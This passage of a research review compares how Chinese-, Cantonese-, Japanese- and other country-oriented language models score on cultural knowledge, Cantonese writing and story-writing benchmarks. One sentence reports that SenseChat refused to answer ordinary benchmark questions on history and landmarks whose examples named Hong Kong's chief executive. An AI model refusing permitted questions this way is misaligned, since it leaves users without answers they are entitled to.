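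The new text raised the 8B model's cultural score by 5 to 9 points, and post-training after the merge then changed it by as much as 19. Differences in post-training among the eighteen models could therefore hide a 5 to 9 point effect.

### Knowing about Hong Kong and writing in Cantonese

The models' writing changed much less than their multiple-choice scores, which measure what a model can recognise. Cheng and colleagues gave the merged models a school arithmetic problem in Cantonese about selling ducks' eggs and told them to reply in Hong Kong Cantonese. Both found the right answer, 18 dollars. But the 8B model reasoned in simplified Written Chinese, as Qwen's own assistant did, and even in its final answer it counted eggs with 只, where traditional Cantonese text uses 隻. The 30B model began its reasoning in Cantonese but later slipped into Written Chinese, using 現在 for "now" instead of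 the Cantonese 而家.

The language in which the merged models reasoned thus came mostly from Qwen's post-training, not from the new text. Training on Cantonese example answers removed the simplified characters, but it also caused the missing and circular reasoning. Only after reinforcement learning could both models reason and answer consistently in Cantonese while recovering some of the lost ability. In this stage, a program scores each response, and the model learns to produce responses that score well. In simplified form, the score was:

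score = language × script × format × (correctness + other qualities) / 2

When the request was for Cantonese, the language factor was 1 for Cantonese or mixed text, 0.1 for Written Chinese, and 0 for text mainly in Latin letters. The script factor began to fall once more than 5% of the characters were simplified and reached zero at 20%. Multiplying the score by these factors prevented the model from sacrificing Cantonese for accuracy. It could have done so if language had only added points, because language would have counted for an eighth of the score and a correct answer was worth more.

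When the researchers asked the 30B model for mathematics answers in Written Chinese after the first round of this training, it wrote 87.1% of them in Cantonese. A model meant to write for both Hong Kong and the mainland would need to switch between Cantonese and Written Chinese.

In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, Jinnai (2026) rewarded both the ordinary Qwen3-8B and its Swallow version for reasoning in Japanese. Swallow is a series of models that Japanese researchers make by continuing the pretraining of existing ones. After 15,000 steps, the ordinary model had used Japanese in only 6 of 192 reasoning samples. The Swallow version used Japanese every time within a few hundred steps, although without the reward it had reasoned mostly in English on English questions. Jinnai concludes that the Japanese text and the reward were both necessary. However, the Swallow version also had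 different post-training, so the text may not fully explain the difference.

Cheng and colleagues' reward scores vocabulary and script, not wit or emotional tone. It would probably treat a Hong Kong film title such as 緣份的天空 as Written Chinese and penalise it.

### Other Cantonese-adapted models

*CantoNLU* (Min, Ng and colleagues, 2025) compares four BERT models. BERT is an older and much smaller kind of model that analyses text but is not designed to write it. The first model was trained on Mandarin. The researchers made the second by continuing the first model's pretraining on about 700 million characters of Cantonese, and the third by training a new model from scratch on the same Cantonese text. Other developers had adapted the fourth from the same Mandarin model. The researchers tested all four on seven tasks, including recognising the sense of an ambiguous word, judging the sentiment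 of restaurant reviews, and analysing grammar.

| Model | Average score | Word senses | Parts of speech | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin only | 67.5 | 78.9 | 74.6 | 93.2 |
| Mandarin, then Cantonese (Min and colleagues) | 68.0 | 85.3 | 74.8 | 87.5 |
| Mandarin, then Cantonese (other developers) | 69.4 | 92.7 | 72.2 | 93.2 |
| Cantonese only | 65.1 | 70.6 | 78.2 | 82.6 |

The first two rows give the cleanest comparison, because the other developers have not published their data or methods. The extra Cantonese raised the average by only half a point. It helped most with word senses, where Cantonese and Mandarin vocabulary differ, but accuracy at inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) fell by nearly six points. The Cantonese-only model was best at grammar but worst overall. With so little Cantonese text available, a model apparently does better if it learns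 Mandarin first.

A study of reading comes a little closer to style because it tests whether a model predicts the same words as readers do. People tend to look longer at words they do not expect. Zhang, Chersoni and Momenian (2026), in *Do Cantonese-Adapted Language Models Better Predict Cantonese Reading?*, used eye-tracking records of thirty native speakers reading a Cantonese translation of *The Little Prince*. They first used features such as word length, frequency and position to predict how long people would look at each word. They then added four measures based on a language model's predictions and recorded how much the error fell.

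The study compared two models given more Cantonese text with the models they were made from. CantoneseLLM-7B, an earlier model from the team behind CantoneseLLM v2, reduced the error in total viewing time by 1.25 milliseconds, compared with 0.82 for its starting model, Qwen2.5-7B. JED351, a very small model given only about 50 megabytes of Cantonese Wikipedia text, reduced the error by 0.41 milliseconds, compared with 0.65 for its starting model. The benefit seems to depend on adding a large amount of Cantonese text.

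The benefits were small, however. Even the best model reduced the error by less than 2%. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the pairs do not isolate the effect of Cantonese text, because CantoneseLLM-7B had instruction tuning as well and JED351 had an altered vocabulary.

All these Cantonese models except the Cantonese-only BERT started as Mandarin or multilingual models. This makes them useful for before-and-after comparisons but hard to treat as a separate "Cantonese-oriented" group. In the comparison of eighteen models, for example, CantoneseLLM v2 would have to count as another Qwen model.

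### What do Japanese models show?

Japanese researchers and companies have adapted many more models, using far more text. Cheng and colleagues put Swallow's training text at 200 billion tokens, about 250 times as much as they used themselves.

In the main early analysis, *Why We Build Local Large Language Models* (December 2024), Saito, Mizuki and colleagues tested 35 Japanese, English and multilingual models on 19 benchmarks. They used only base models so that differences in post-training would not affect the results. They then used principal component analysis to look for a few underlying abilities that could account for most of the variation in scores.

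The first ability was general and accounted for about 65% of the variation. Models that were good at mathematics, programming or academic subjects in English were also good at them in Japanese, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.98. The second accounted for about 15% and consisted mainly of answering questions about Japan and translating from English into Japanese.

Saito and colleagues compared these abilities with each model's training budget in each language, calculated as the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens in that language. The Japanese ability had a correlation of 0.78 with the logarithm of the Japanese budget, but only 0.16 with that of the English budget. The general ability had a correlation of 0.92 with the English budget.

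The translation result is the most relevant to retitling foreign films, which is partly translation and requires writing in the local language. But summarising in Japanese also requires writing Japanese, and performance on that task correlated with general ability. A benefit to translation therefore does not imply a benefit to all writing. The 35 models also came from many developers, so other differences between them could partly explain the correlations.

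A 2026 follow-up compares adapted models directly with their starting points. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, tested four such pairs. NIILC and JAQKET are sets of questions that test knowledge of Japan:

| Starting model and adapted version | NIILC | JAQKET | Mathematics in Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B → Swallow | 30.7 → 58.3 | 27.5 → 65.5 | 53.2 → 60.0 |
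| Qwen2.5-32B base → Bakeneko | 35.4 → 32.3 | 48.4 → 51.2 | 82.4 → 84.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B assistant → ABEJA | 26.8 → 42.5 | 49.9 → 70.5 | 76.0 → 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B assistant → ELYZA | 26.8 → 36.2 | 49.9 → 61.7 | 76.0 → 69.2 |

Three of the four adapted models gained a good deal of knowledge about Japan, but two of those three got worse at mathematics in Japanese despite the extra Japanese text. All four also had further instruction tuning, so continued pretraining may not explain every gain or loss.

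Across a wider set of models, Takase and Honda found that cultural scores rose by roughly the same number of points with each doubling of the computing power used to train on Japanese. Adapted models followed a similar trend to models trained from scratch. For cultural knowledge, the amount of text in the culture's language seems to matter more than the model a developer starts with. However, the trend explains only a little over half of the variation, and for many models Takase and Honda had to estimate the share of Japanese in the training data from text the models generated.

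The pattern is similar for knowledge of more obscure culture. *Do Large Language Models Know Folktales?* (Tsutsumi and Jinnai, 2025) tested 31 models on 809 questions about *yokai*, the supernatural creatures of Japanese folklore. Models with Japanese training did better than English-centred ones, and versions of Llama 3 with continued pretraining in Japanese did especially well.

In Jinnai's experiment, the ordinary Qwen3-8B and its Swallow version judged everyday moral situations in Japanese, some from a Japanese source and others translated from an English-language one. Swallow scored 17.5 points higher on the Japanese situations (88.3% against 70.8%) but only 3 points higher on the translated ones (75.9% against 72.9%). Better reading of Japanese should have helped with both, so most of the gain on the Japanese situations probably came from learning Japanese norms. When Jinnai then trained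 the Swallow version to reason in Japanese, mainly on mathematics, programming and logic, both scores fell slightly.

Training a model on more Japanese text can make it worse at technical work, even in Japanese. *JOR-Bench* (2026) compares Swallow and Qwen3 models of the same size on operations research problems, such as scheduling and allocating resources. At 8 billion parameters, Swallow's average was 18.7 points lower than Qwen3's in English and 23.5 points lower in Japanese. At 32 billion, the gaps were 13.7 and 7.4 points.

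### The missing test of writing

No published study seems to have measured a model's culturally specific writing before and after continued pretraining. The closest studies measure other qualities of writing. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) describes training Qwen2.5-32B on another 30 billion tokens, chosen mainly for good writing, before reinforcement learning. The model wrote better long texts than a version without the extra training, but the study did not examine which culture's style it wrote in.

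*COIG-Writer* (2025) reports that 1,665 examples of Chinese creative writing, with the reasoning behind them, helped models more in Chinese than in English. The paper calls this strong evidence that creative skill is tied to language and culture. It also says the examples may have done little for English because their content was Chinese, or because there were too few for English.

*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) raises a problem for any such test. The researchers continued a base model's pretraining on creative writing, then restored its ability to follow instructions with the same kind of weight arithmetic that Cheng and colleagues used. They had to decide how much of the post-training to add back to keep the variety the model had gained from the new text. Cheng and colleagues added all of it, which may have overridden some of what their models had learned about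 writing.

The missing test would be easy to run. Qwen3-8B is already among the eighteen models, and Cheng and colleagues have released their merged version of it. Researchers could ask that version to write for the same films and brands. If models learn style from Hong Kong text, the merged version's Hong Kong titles and slogans should improve more than its mainland ones.

Readers from both regions would have to judge the writing, since the existing classifiers are built on Qwen3-8B itself. A second copy of Qwen3-8B, trained further on the same amount of mainland text, would show whether any improvement came from the Hong Kong text or just from more training.

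## Do Chinese- and Cantonese-oriented models know more about Chinese and Hong Kong culture?

Cultural knowledge is easier to test than style because the questions have right answers, and researchers have compared many more models on it. The main training language should also matter most here, because models learn facts from their training text and much of the writing about China is in Chinese.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models*, found large gaps in favour of Chinese models. They put 629 questions about traditional Chinese culture to six Chinese and four American models, with web search and extended reasoning turned off. The last column converts each gap into a number of questions:

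| Type of question | Questions | Chinese models' lead (points) | Lead in questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 456 | 6.52 | about 30 |
| Fill in the blank | 144 | 10.71 | about 15 |
| Short answer | 29 | 16.38 | about 5 |

The American models did worst on literary classics, poetry and historical figures. The two groups were close in the other three subjects, including history and opera.

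Unlike the comparison of film titles and slogans, this one has the advantage that each of the ten models comes from a different company. They are also all large models from 2025, so differences in size and age are less of a problem. But Liu and colleagues did not test whether the gap between the groups is large relative to the differences within them, or control for anything else about the models. On short answers, Moonshot's Kimi-K2 got 24 of the 29 questions right and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 got 6, a difference almost four times the gap between the groups. If GPT-5.1 had answered 15 correctly, that gap would have shrunk from 16 points to about 9.

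The two groups also missed some of the same questions. All four American models and three of the six Chinese models failed a question on the four great tragedies of the Yuan dynasty. GPT-5.1 identified the subject of a line of verse, which DeepSeek-V3.2 could not do.

Scores on short-answer questions also depend on a model's writing style. Two researchers marked an answer by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrong because it was too brief, and developers largely set answer length in post-training. The questions come from a 2018 student competition whose organisers had put the material online, so a model trained on more Chinese web pages is more likely to have seen the quiz itself.

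### Comparing Chinese culture with other cultures

A model that does well on Chinese culture may just be a better model. One way to check is to ask it about other cultures too. Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, did this with 150 questions each on Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, which they asked in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 10 by comparing it with one written by a person. GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.93 with those of native speakers. These are some of the averages:

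| Model | Chinese | Arab | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.28 | 4.61 | 3.78 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.49 | 5.33 | 5.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.78 | 3.30 | 2.63 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.61 | 7.04 | 6.55 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.69 | 5.93 | 5.82 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9.16 | 8.04 | 8.45 |
| GPT-4o | 8.73 | 8.05 | 8.27 |

Qwen2.5-7B beat Gemma-2-9B on Chinese culture but did worse on the other two cultures. A difference in general quality can't explain that reversal, so it is better evidence of a language effect than an overall lead would be. Qwen2.5-72B beat Llama-3.3-70B on all three cultures, but its lead on Chinese culture was about twice its average lead on the other two. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o differed only slightly on each culture. These comparisons still don't separate the effect of Chinese text in pretraining from the effect of Alibaba's attention to Chinese users in post-training.

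#### Which kinds of knowledge differ?

The *CARE* questions fall into five categories, with 30 test questions on each culture in each category. "Entities" are things such as foods, places and works of art, and "literacy" covers language, proverbs and slang. These are four large models' scores on Chinese culture:

| Model | Entities | Social norms | Literacy | Opinions | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
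| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.96 | 9.03 | 9.30 | 9.30 | 9.23 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.42 | 9.06 | 8.53 | 8.96 | 8.09 |
| GPT-4o | 8.39 | 8.72 | 8.06 | 9.43 | 9.00 |
| Mistral-Large | 7.57 | 8.24 | 6.66 | 8.96 | 8.58 |

The Chinese models led on entities, norms and literacy, though Qwen's lead over GPT-4o on entities was negligible. On opinions and common sense, GPT-4o and Mistral-Large, from a French company, were about as good as the Chinese models.

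Guo and colleagues suggest that people rarely write down common sense in their own language because everyone around them already knows it, while foreigners ask about it and explain it to one another, often in English. One such question is whether the time on a Chinese cinema ticket is when the film starts or when the trailers do. When the researchers looked for answers online, searches in English found better pages on common sense and norms, while searches in the local language found better pages on entities, opinions and literacy. Chinese annotators knew the answers to all of the common-sense questions but only half of those on entities.

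The explanation is plausible but doesn't fit all the scores. Web pages were even less helpful on Chinese social norms than on common sense, yet the Chinese models led on norms. DeepSeek-V3 also had the highest score for common sense. With 30 questions in a category, differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance. GPT-4o also marked its own answers.

*Do You Know About My Nation?* (Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern, but stronger, for plain facts. It tested eight models on wars, leaders, national parks and monuments in nine countries. The models often answered more accurately about a country in English than in its own main language. Averaged over all nine countries, GPT-4 located 96% of the monuments when asked in English and 81% when asked in Chinese. However, the lists came from English Wikipedia, which favours facts well documented in English.

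#### Can post-training make up the difference?

Guo and colleagues also trained the smaller models on people's preferences between answers to cultural questions. Gemma-2-9B then scored 7.90 on Chinese social norms and 7.26 on common sense, ahead of Qwen2.5-7B with the same training (7.66 and 6.90). Gemma was still about two points behind on entities and literacy. A modest amount of post-training evidently can't teach a model thousands of names, proverbs and slang terms it hasn't already learned.

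The Japanese results separate the effects of the two stages more clearly. Preference training alone raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on Japanese culture from 2.63 to 3.11. The Swallow version, with continued pretraining on Japanese text and its own instruction tuning, scored 5.69. Preference training then raised that to 6.01, which was higher than the score of the ordinary Llama-3.3-70B, a model almost nine times as large. Training on text in a culture's language can therefore improve a model's knowledge of that culture more than a large increase in size.

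Even so, models from one family can differ as much as models from different countries. In *CultureScope*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested models on about 11,200 questions on Chinese culture in Chinese and the same number in English. In Chinese, Qwen2.5-14B answered 87.1% correctly and Qwen2.5-32B 58.6%. The 32B model scored 79.8% in English, slightly more than the 14B model, so it probably had the knowledge but had trouble using it in Chinese or giving its answers in the expected form. GPT-4o scored 77.3% in Chinese and DeepSeek-V3 67.5%. Testing only these two and Qwen2.5-32B in Chinese would have suggested that GPT-4o, the English-oriented model, knew the most about Chinese culture.

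### How large is the advantage in Mandarin?

Questions about culture test reading as well as knowledge, so it helps to know how much better Chinese models are at Chinese. Wang, Jo and Mimno measured this with information parity, the ratio of a model's surprisal for English text to its surprisal for a translation. If a model's surprisal is 100 units for the English and 125 for the Mandarin, its parity for Mandarin is 0.8. The researchers used 997 English sentences, mostly from Wikipedia-style sources, and their professional translations. Because the ratio uses English as the baseline, a model with poor English gets higher parity in every other language.

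The models were all of similar size, which removes most of the effect of size. The correlation between the two groups' parity scores was about 0.93, and it was above 0.98 on a reading comprehension test. Chinese and Western developers evidently produce models with similar strengths and weaknesses. Wang, Jo and Mimno attribute this to shared training data and to competition on the same, mostly English, benchmarks.

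In Mandarin, however, every Chinese-developed model had higher parity than every Western-developed one when the text was in simplified characters. Poor English can't be the reason, because it would have raised the Chinese group's scores in French and German as well. The comparison therefore comes close to isolating the effect of the language, although some of the ten models are closely related. One DeepSeek model is a version of Qwen, and another is a version of Llama, which the researchers left out of the group comparison.

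The Cantonese result is weaker. Chinese-developed models also had higher parity on Cantonese, and varied less, but the paper's summary describes Mandarin as the only exception to the general pattern. The reading test did not include Cantonese, so the result depends on one measure. It may also reflect training on Mandarin, since written Cantonese shares much of its vocabulary with Written Chinese and a model could predict Cantonese sentences better without having seen more Cantonese.

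### Do Chinese models know Hong Kong?

The largest test of knowledge about Hong Kong has 26,698 multiple-choice questions, many from local school exams and quizzes. *Measuring Hong Kong Massive Multi-Task Language Understanding* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare twenty models. DeepSeek-V3 came first with 74.8%, followed by GPT-4o (70.3%) and Qwen2.5-72B (69.1%). Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 66.7%. Qwen2.5-7B scored 57.2%, matching Gemma-2-27B and beating Llama-3-8B by 12 points.

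The questions cover science as well as culture, so the science scores provide another check on general ability. DeepSeek-V3 was half a point behind GPT-4o in science and mathematics but 7.3 points ahead in the humanities, as one would expect if Chinese text had taught it more about Chinese culture. But Qwen2.5-72B's lead over Llama-3-70B was larger in science and mathematics (12.3 points) than in the humanities (9.0), so it seems to reflect general ability, or better reading of Chinese, more than special knowledge of Hong Kong.

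*HKCanto-Eval* tests culture and language separately. Its 277 cultural questions cover food, landmarks, slang, daily life and local geography. Another set of questions is about how Cantonese characters sound and how people write them, and a third task is to transcribe Cantonese pronunciations in the Roman alphabet. The table gives scores on culture with five examples, on all the linguistic tasks together, and the error rate in the transcriptions, where lower is better:

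| Model | Culture | Linguistic tasks | Transcription errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.2% | 76.7% | 5.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.0% | 70.8% | 7.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.4% | 56.0% | 31.3% |
| Baidu's Ernie 4.0 | 75.2% | 62.8% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2 72B | 77.7% | 43.3% | 74.0% |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 72.9% | 25.4% | 79.6% |
| CLLM 34B (Cantonese) | 76.7% | 59.7% | 23.4% |
| SenseChat (Cantonese) | 77.4% | 52.8% | 54.4% |

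On culture, the best closed models from both countries had similar scores, slightly above or below the human average of 75.6%. Among open models, the Chinese ones did better, especially at larger sizes. Qwen2 72B beat Llama 3.1 70B by 13 points, and Yi 1.5 34B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, beat Gemma 2 27B by 12. At 7 to 9 billion parameters, Qwen2 and Yi 1.5 were only 2 to 6 points ahead of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2.

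The order of Qwen and Llama reversed on the linguistic tasks, where Qwen2 72B scored 13 points lower than Llama 3.1 70B and made more than twice as many transcription errors. A Chinese-oriented model can learn facts about Hong Kong from Written Chinese without knowing much Cantonese. But a model has to learn Cantonese pronunciation from dictionaries, textbooks and other explanations, because the characters don't reliably show it and Cantonese texts seldom spell it out. Some of these explanations are in English, which may have helped GPT-4o.

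Knowing Mandarin can even lead a model to make mistakes in Cantonese. The benchmark paper links many wrong answers about Cantonese homophones to characters that sound alike in Mandarin. The closed Chinese models were good at spotting similar-looking characters, but the paper attributes this to knowledge of simplified Chinese that did not carry over to Cantonese items. The scores only partly support that explanation, because Ernie and ByteDance's Doubao were better than GPT-4o at choosing the right character for a Cantonese word (80.8% against 65.4%), though worse at reasoning about how characters are built.

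#### What does Cantonese training add?

CLLM provides the clearest evidence because its developers built it by further training Yi 1.5 on about 400 million tokens of Hong Kong content. The 34B version gained about 4 points on culture overall and 11 on language and expressions, and its transcription error rate fell from 79.6% to 23.4%. The 6B version gained 5 points on culture and 14 on language and expressions, but hardly improved at transcription. As with the later CantoneseLLM v2, training on local text improved the models' local knowledge.

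According to the benchmark's developers, SenseChat's training data included 6 billion tokens specific to Hong Kong, not necessarily all in Cantonese. It is harder to compare with the other models, partly because it refused to answer the questions on history and landmarks, where the worked examples named Hong Kong's chief executive. On the other four categories, it averaged 77.4%, slightly more than Qwen2 72B (76.6%) and GPT-4o (75.6%). It was best at food and local expressions, where a Cantonese model ought to do well, but these differences come to only a few questions.

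None of the Cantonese or Chinese models could reliably tell which words rhyme in Cantonese. The best model, the English-oriented GPT-4o, answered 96% of the 25 questions correctly. SenseChat answered 36% correctly, and Qwen2 72B and CLLM 34B each answered 28%, the same as random guessing. This matters for slogans, because writing a Cantonese rhyme or pun requires knowing how the words sound.

### Do newer models still differ?

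Cheng and colleagues note that models now score close to the maximum on many language- and country-specific tests. When nearly every model scores over 90%, as on the multiple-choice part of Liu and colleagues' quiz, any effect of the training language would be hard to see.

Harder factual questions leave more room. DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), compares its model with five others on Chinese SimpleQA, which, according to LLM Stats, has 3,000 short questions on subjects ranging from culture to engineering. These are the results in *DeepSeek V4*, with scores on a similar test in English:

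| Model | Developer's country | Chinese questions | English questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | US | 85.9 | 75.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | China | 84.4 | 57.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | US | 76.8 | 45.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | US | 76.4 | 46.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | China | 75.9 | 36.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | China | 75.0 | 38.1 |

On the Chinese questions, the Chinese models score an average of 1.3 points below the American ones, compared with 11.4 points below on the English questions. The gap is probably smaller in Chinese mostly because the Chinese test is easier, which brings all the scores closer together, rather than because the Chinese models know relatively more in Chinese. The gap between Gemini and Claude, both American, also shrinks, from 29 points to 10.

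### What can knowledge tell us about writing?

In Wang and colleagues' pyramid of cultural awareness, facts are at the bottom and style is at the top. Five of the models that Wang and colleagues tested on writing also took Cao and colleagues' knowledge test, so it is possible to compare the two. The last two columns give Youden's index, which measures how much a model changes its style between Hong Kong and the mainland:

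| Model | Hong Kong knowledge | Titles: index | Slogans: index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 45.1% | 10.8 | 12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.2% | 29.8 | 16.9 |
| Llama-3-70B | 59.2% | 22.7 | 12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 62.3% | 40.5 | 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69.1% | 63.7 | 13.5 |

Knowledge has a correlation of 0.92 with the index for titles and almost zero with the index for slogans. Five models from two families are too few for a firm conclusion, and larger models may simply be better at both knowledge and titles. But the difference makes sense, because a Hong Kong title often needs only a free rewording of the plot, whereas a slogan may need a Cantonese joke.

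Translation shows a similar gap between understanding a language and writing it. Cao and colleagues had the models translate between Mandarin and Cantonese, and scored how closely their wording matched a reference translation. The average score was 61.1 for translating into Mandarin and 36.5 for translating into Cantonese. GPT-4o scored 71.1 and 41.1 respectively, and Qwen2.5-72B scored 68.8 and 44.8.

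Llama-3-Taiwan-70B scored highest at writing Cantonese, with 62.1 compared with 31.8 for the ordinary Llama-3-70B. It is a version of Llama trained further on traditional Chinese text from Taiwan, where Cantonese is not a main language. Some of the improvement may come from using traditional characters, because a scoring method that compares wording can count a simplified character as an error. The ranking may therefore depend as much on script as on skill in Cantonese. *HKCanto-Eval* also describes BLEU, one of the three measures averaged in the score, as unsuitable for Cantonese.

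A Chinese model can also write better than its knowledge scores suggest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored slightly below Gemini 3.1 Pro on Chinese facts, but *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, in DeepSeek's own comparison of Chinese writing, its model beat Gemini on writing quality for 81% of 836 fiction prompts and on following instructions for only 61%. The comparison judged Chinese prose in general, so DeepSeek's model may write better overall without being better at any particular region's style.

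## Do models built for a country write better stories for its readers?

Film titles and slogans are so short that a model has few chances to get a culture wrong. In a story, the characters have to eat, marry and address their relatives as local readers would expect, so those readers can notice mistakes that wouldn't show up in a title.

Many countries now promote "sovereign" models, which domestic developers build for their own population, usually with local training text. If a model's training language affects how well it writes in a culture's style, these models' stories should appeal especially to readers at home.

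### Home questions and home stories

*Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models in English, French, Chinese, Korean, Thai and Norwegian. It began with 787 multiple-choice questions from citizenship tests, school exams and similar sources, mostly about society, history and geography.

In Chinese, Qwen2-72B came first with 85.3%, four questions out of 109 ahead of GPT-4o, which scored 81.7%. Elsewhere GPT-4o beat the local models. It scored 87.6% in Korean, about 16 points more than HyperClovaX, from the Korean company Naver. In Thai, it scored 72.7%, about 27 points more than Typhoon, a version of Llama 3 8B from the Thai company SCBX. Chae and colleagues conclude that training a model mainly on domestic text does not guarantee a better understanding of the country.

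However, a model that scores below GPT-4o in its home language can still do better in that language than its general ability would predict. Qwen2-7B led Llama 3 8B, a model of similar size, by 39 points in Chinese, but by an average of only 1 point in the other five languages. General ability can't explain that difference, but familiarity with the test might explain some of it, because the Chinese questions came from C-Eval, a public benchmark on which Qwen's developer, Alibaba, reports its own results.

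Chae and colleagues tested for a home advantage by comparing average scores. Models got 77.3% in their home languages and 65.0% in the others, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.108). But this test ignored the fact that some models are better than others and that the Thai questions were much harder than the English ones. A regression can allow for both:

score = *model* + *language* + *b* × home

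"Home" is 1 when a model is tested in its developer's target language and 0 otherwise. Fitting the published scores with this variable gives a home advantage of about 10 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 16. This estimate is a new calculation, not a result from the paper. The interval is probably too narrow because several of the ten models are related, including three versions of Llama 3.

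#### How did readers rate the stories?

For the story test, Chae and colleagues chose one well-known novel per country, such as Mo Yan's *Red Sorghum* for China and Knut Hamsun's *Hunger* for Norway. They gave each model an excerpt and some background, and asked for a short story that reflected the society of the time. Native speakers, who did not know which model had written what, rated the stories from 1 to 5 on fluency, relevance, coherence, resemblance to a novel, and fit with the culture. These are the averages of the five ratings:

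| Model | Home language | English | French | Chinese | Korean | Thai | Norwegian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | English | 4.0 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Mistral-123B | French | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2-72B | Chinese | 3.3 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| HyperClovaX | Korean | 2.6 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | English | 3.0 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
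| Ministral-8B | French | 2.8 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | Chinese | 2.6 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Exaone 3 7.8B | Korean | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Typhoon 8B | Thai | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Nordic Llama 3 8B | Norwegian | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

GPT-4o wrote the best-rated Chinese story, with 4.5 on every criterion. Qwen2-72B got 4.0 on all of them except resemblance to a novel, where it matched GPT-4o. But only two people rated the Chinese stories, so a half-point difference amounts to one extra point from one rater. The fifteen raters across all languages, two or three per language, agreed least about cultural fit, with an average weighted kappa of 0.22.

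The same regression gives a home advantage of about 0.3 points for stories, with an interval from just below zero to 0.7. The figure is nearly the same using only the ratings for cultural fit. The models' averages across all languages range from 1.6 to 4.4. A home advantage in writing is therefore plausible but small compared with the differences between models.

The regression can't separate the effect of training text from the effects of a developer's other priorities. Naver, for example, probably also took extra care with Korean post-training, and most of these developers have not disclosed their training data.

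#### Why did a Korean model write well in Norwegian?

HyperClovaX averaged 4.2 for its Norwegian story, higher than any model except GPT-4o, while the Nordic model averaged 1.3. Chae and colleagues suggest that HyperClovaX did well because of its strong multilingual pretraining.

Model size is a simpler explanation. The four models classed as large, including HyperClovaX, averaged 3.7 to 4.6 in Norwegian, while the six small ones averaged 1.3 to 2.8. HyperClovaX showed no unusual knowledge of Norway, answering 61.4% of the Norwegian questions correctly, slightly fewer than Llama 3 8B. The task also required little such knowledge, because the prompt explained that *Hunger* is about a starving writer wandering through nineteenth-century Oslo. A capable model could write a good deal about hunger and pride from that description. Chance may also have affected the scores, since there were only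 one story and two raters.

### Models adapted for a country

The research institute AI Sweden made the Nordic model by training Llama 3 8B further. This lowered its score on the Norwegian questions by 1 point and its scores in the other five languages by 9 to 25 points. The Nordic text seems to have protected the model's knowledge of Norway from damage caused by something else in the training.

The text did not keep the model's writing from getting worse. Its Norwegian story was rated 1.5 points lower than Llama's, a larger drop than in any other language except Thai. Typhoon showed no more knowledge of Thailand than Llama did, but the two readers' fluency rating for its Thai story rose from 1.0 to 3.0, while their rating for cultural fit fell from 3.5 to 3.0.

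Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Foreign*, made more comparisons of this kind with models built for India. They tested six Indian models and six global ones, including the starting points of four of the Indian models. These are the percentages of correct answers to 46 questions about Indian customs and 20 about American ones:

| Starting model and Indian version | India | United States |
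|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B → Gajendra | 57 → 45 | 69 → 59 |
| Llama 2 7B → Airavata | 57 → 52 | 69 → 70 |
| Gemma 7B → Aryabhatta | 50 → 53 | 82 → 74 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B → Sarvam-M | 81 → 79 | 92 → 87 |

Three of the four models scored lower on questions about India after the adaptation. Agarwal and colleagues report all four changes as statistically significant, but their test had only 46 questions. They asked each one 120 times with the answers in different orders, and these repeats are not independent evidence. Sarvam-M's loss amounts to about one question. It did worse on 29 questions about Indian etiquette, such as whether a guest may pass the salt with the left hand, scoring 35% compared with 61% for the Mistral model.

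These results seem to contradict the Hong Kong and Japanese experiments, in which extra local text usually raised cultural scores. The reason may be who wrote the text. Agarwal and colleagues found that nearly all the Indian models relied on example answers that developers had translated from English, or on very small amounts of local data. Gajendra, for instance, was trained on instructions machine-translated from English into Indian languages. Such text gives a model more Hindi, but the customs and assumptions in it may still be American. The same could happen with Cantonese if developers made up for scarce text by translating English or mainland material.

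#### Do local suggestions make writing more local?

Agarwal and colleagues also tested how the models affect people's writing. They recruited 115 people in India to each write three short essays, on a favourite food, festival and public figure, and a short email asking a boss for leave. Some wrote unaided, and others received suggestions from either GPT-4o or Sarvam-M, the Indian model, as they typed.

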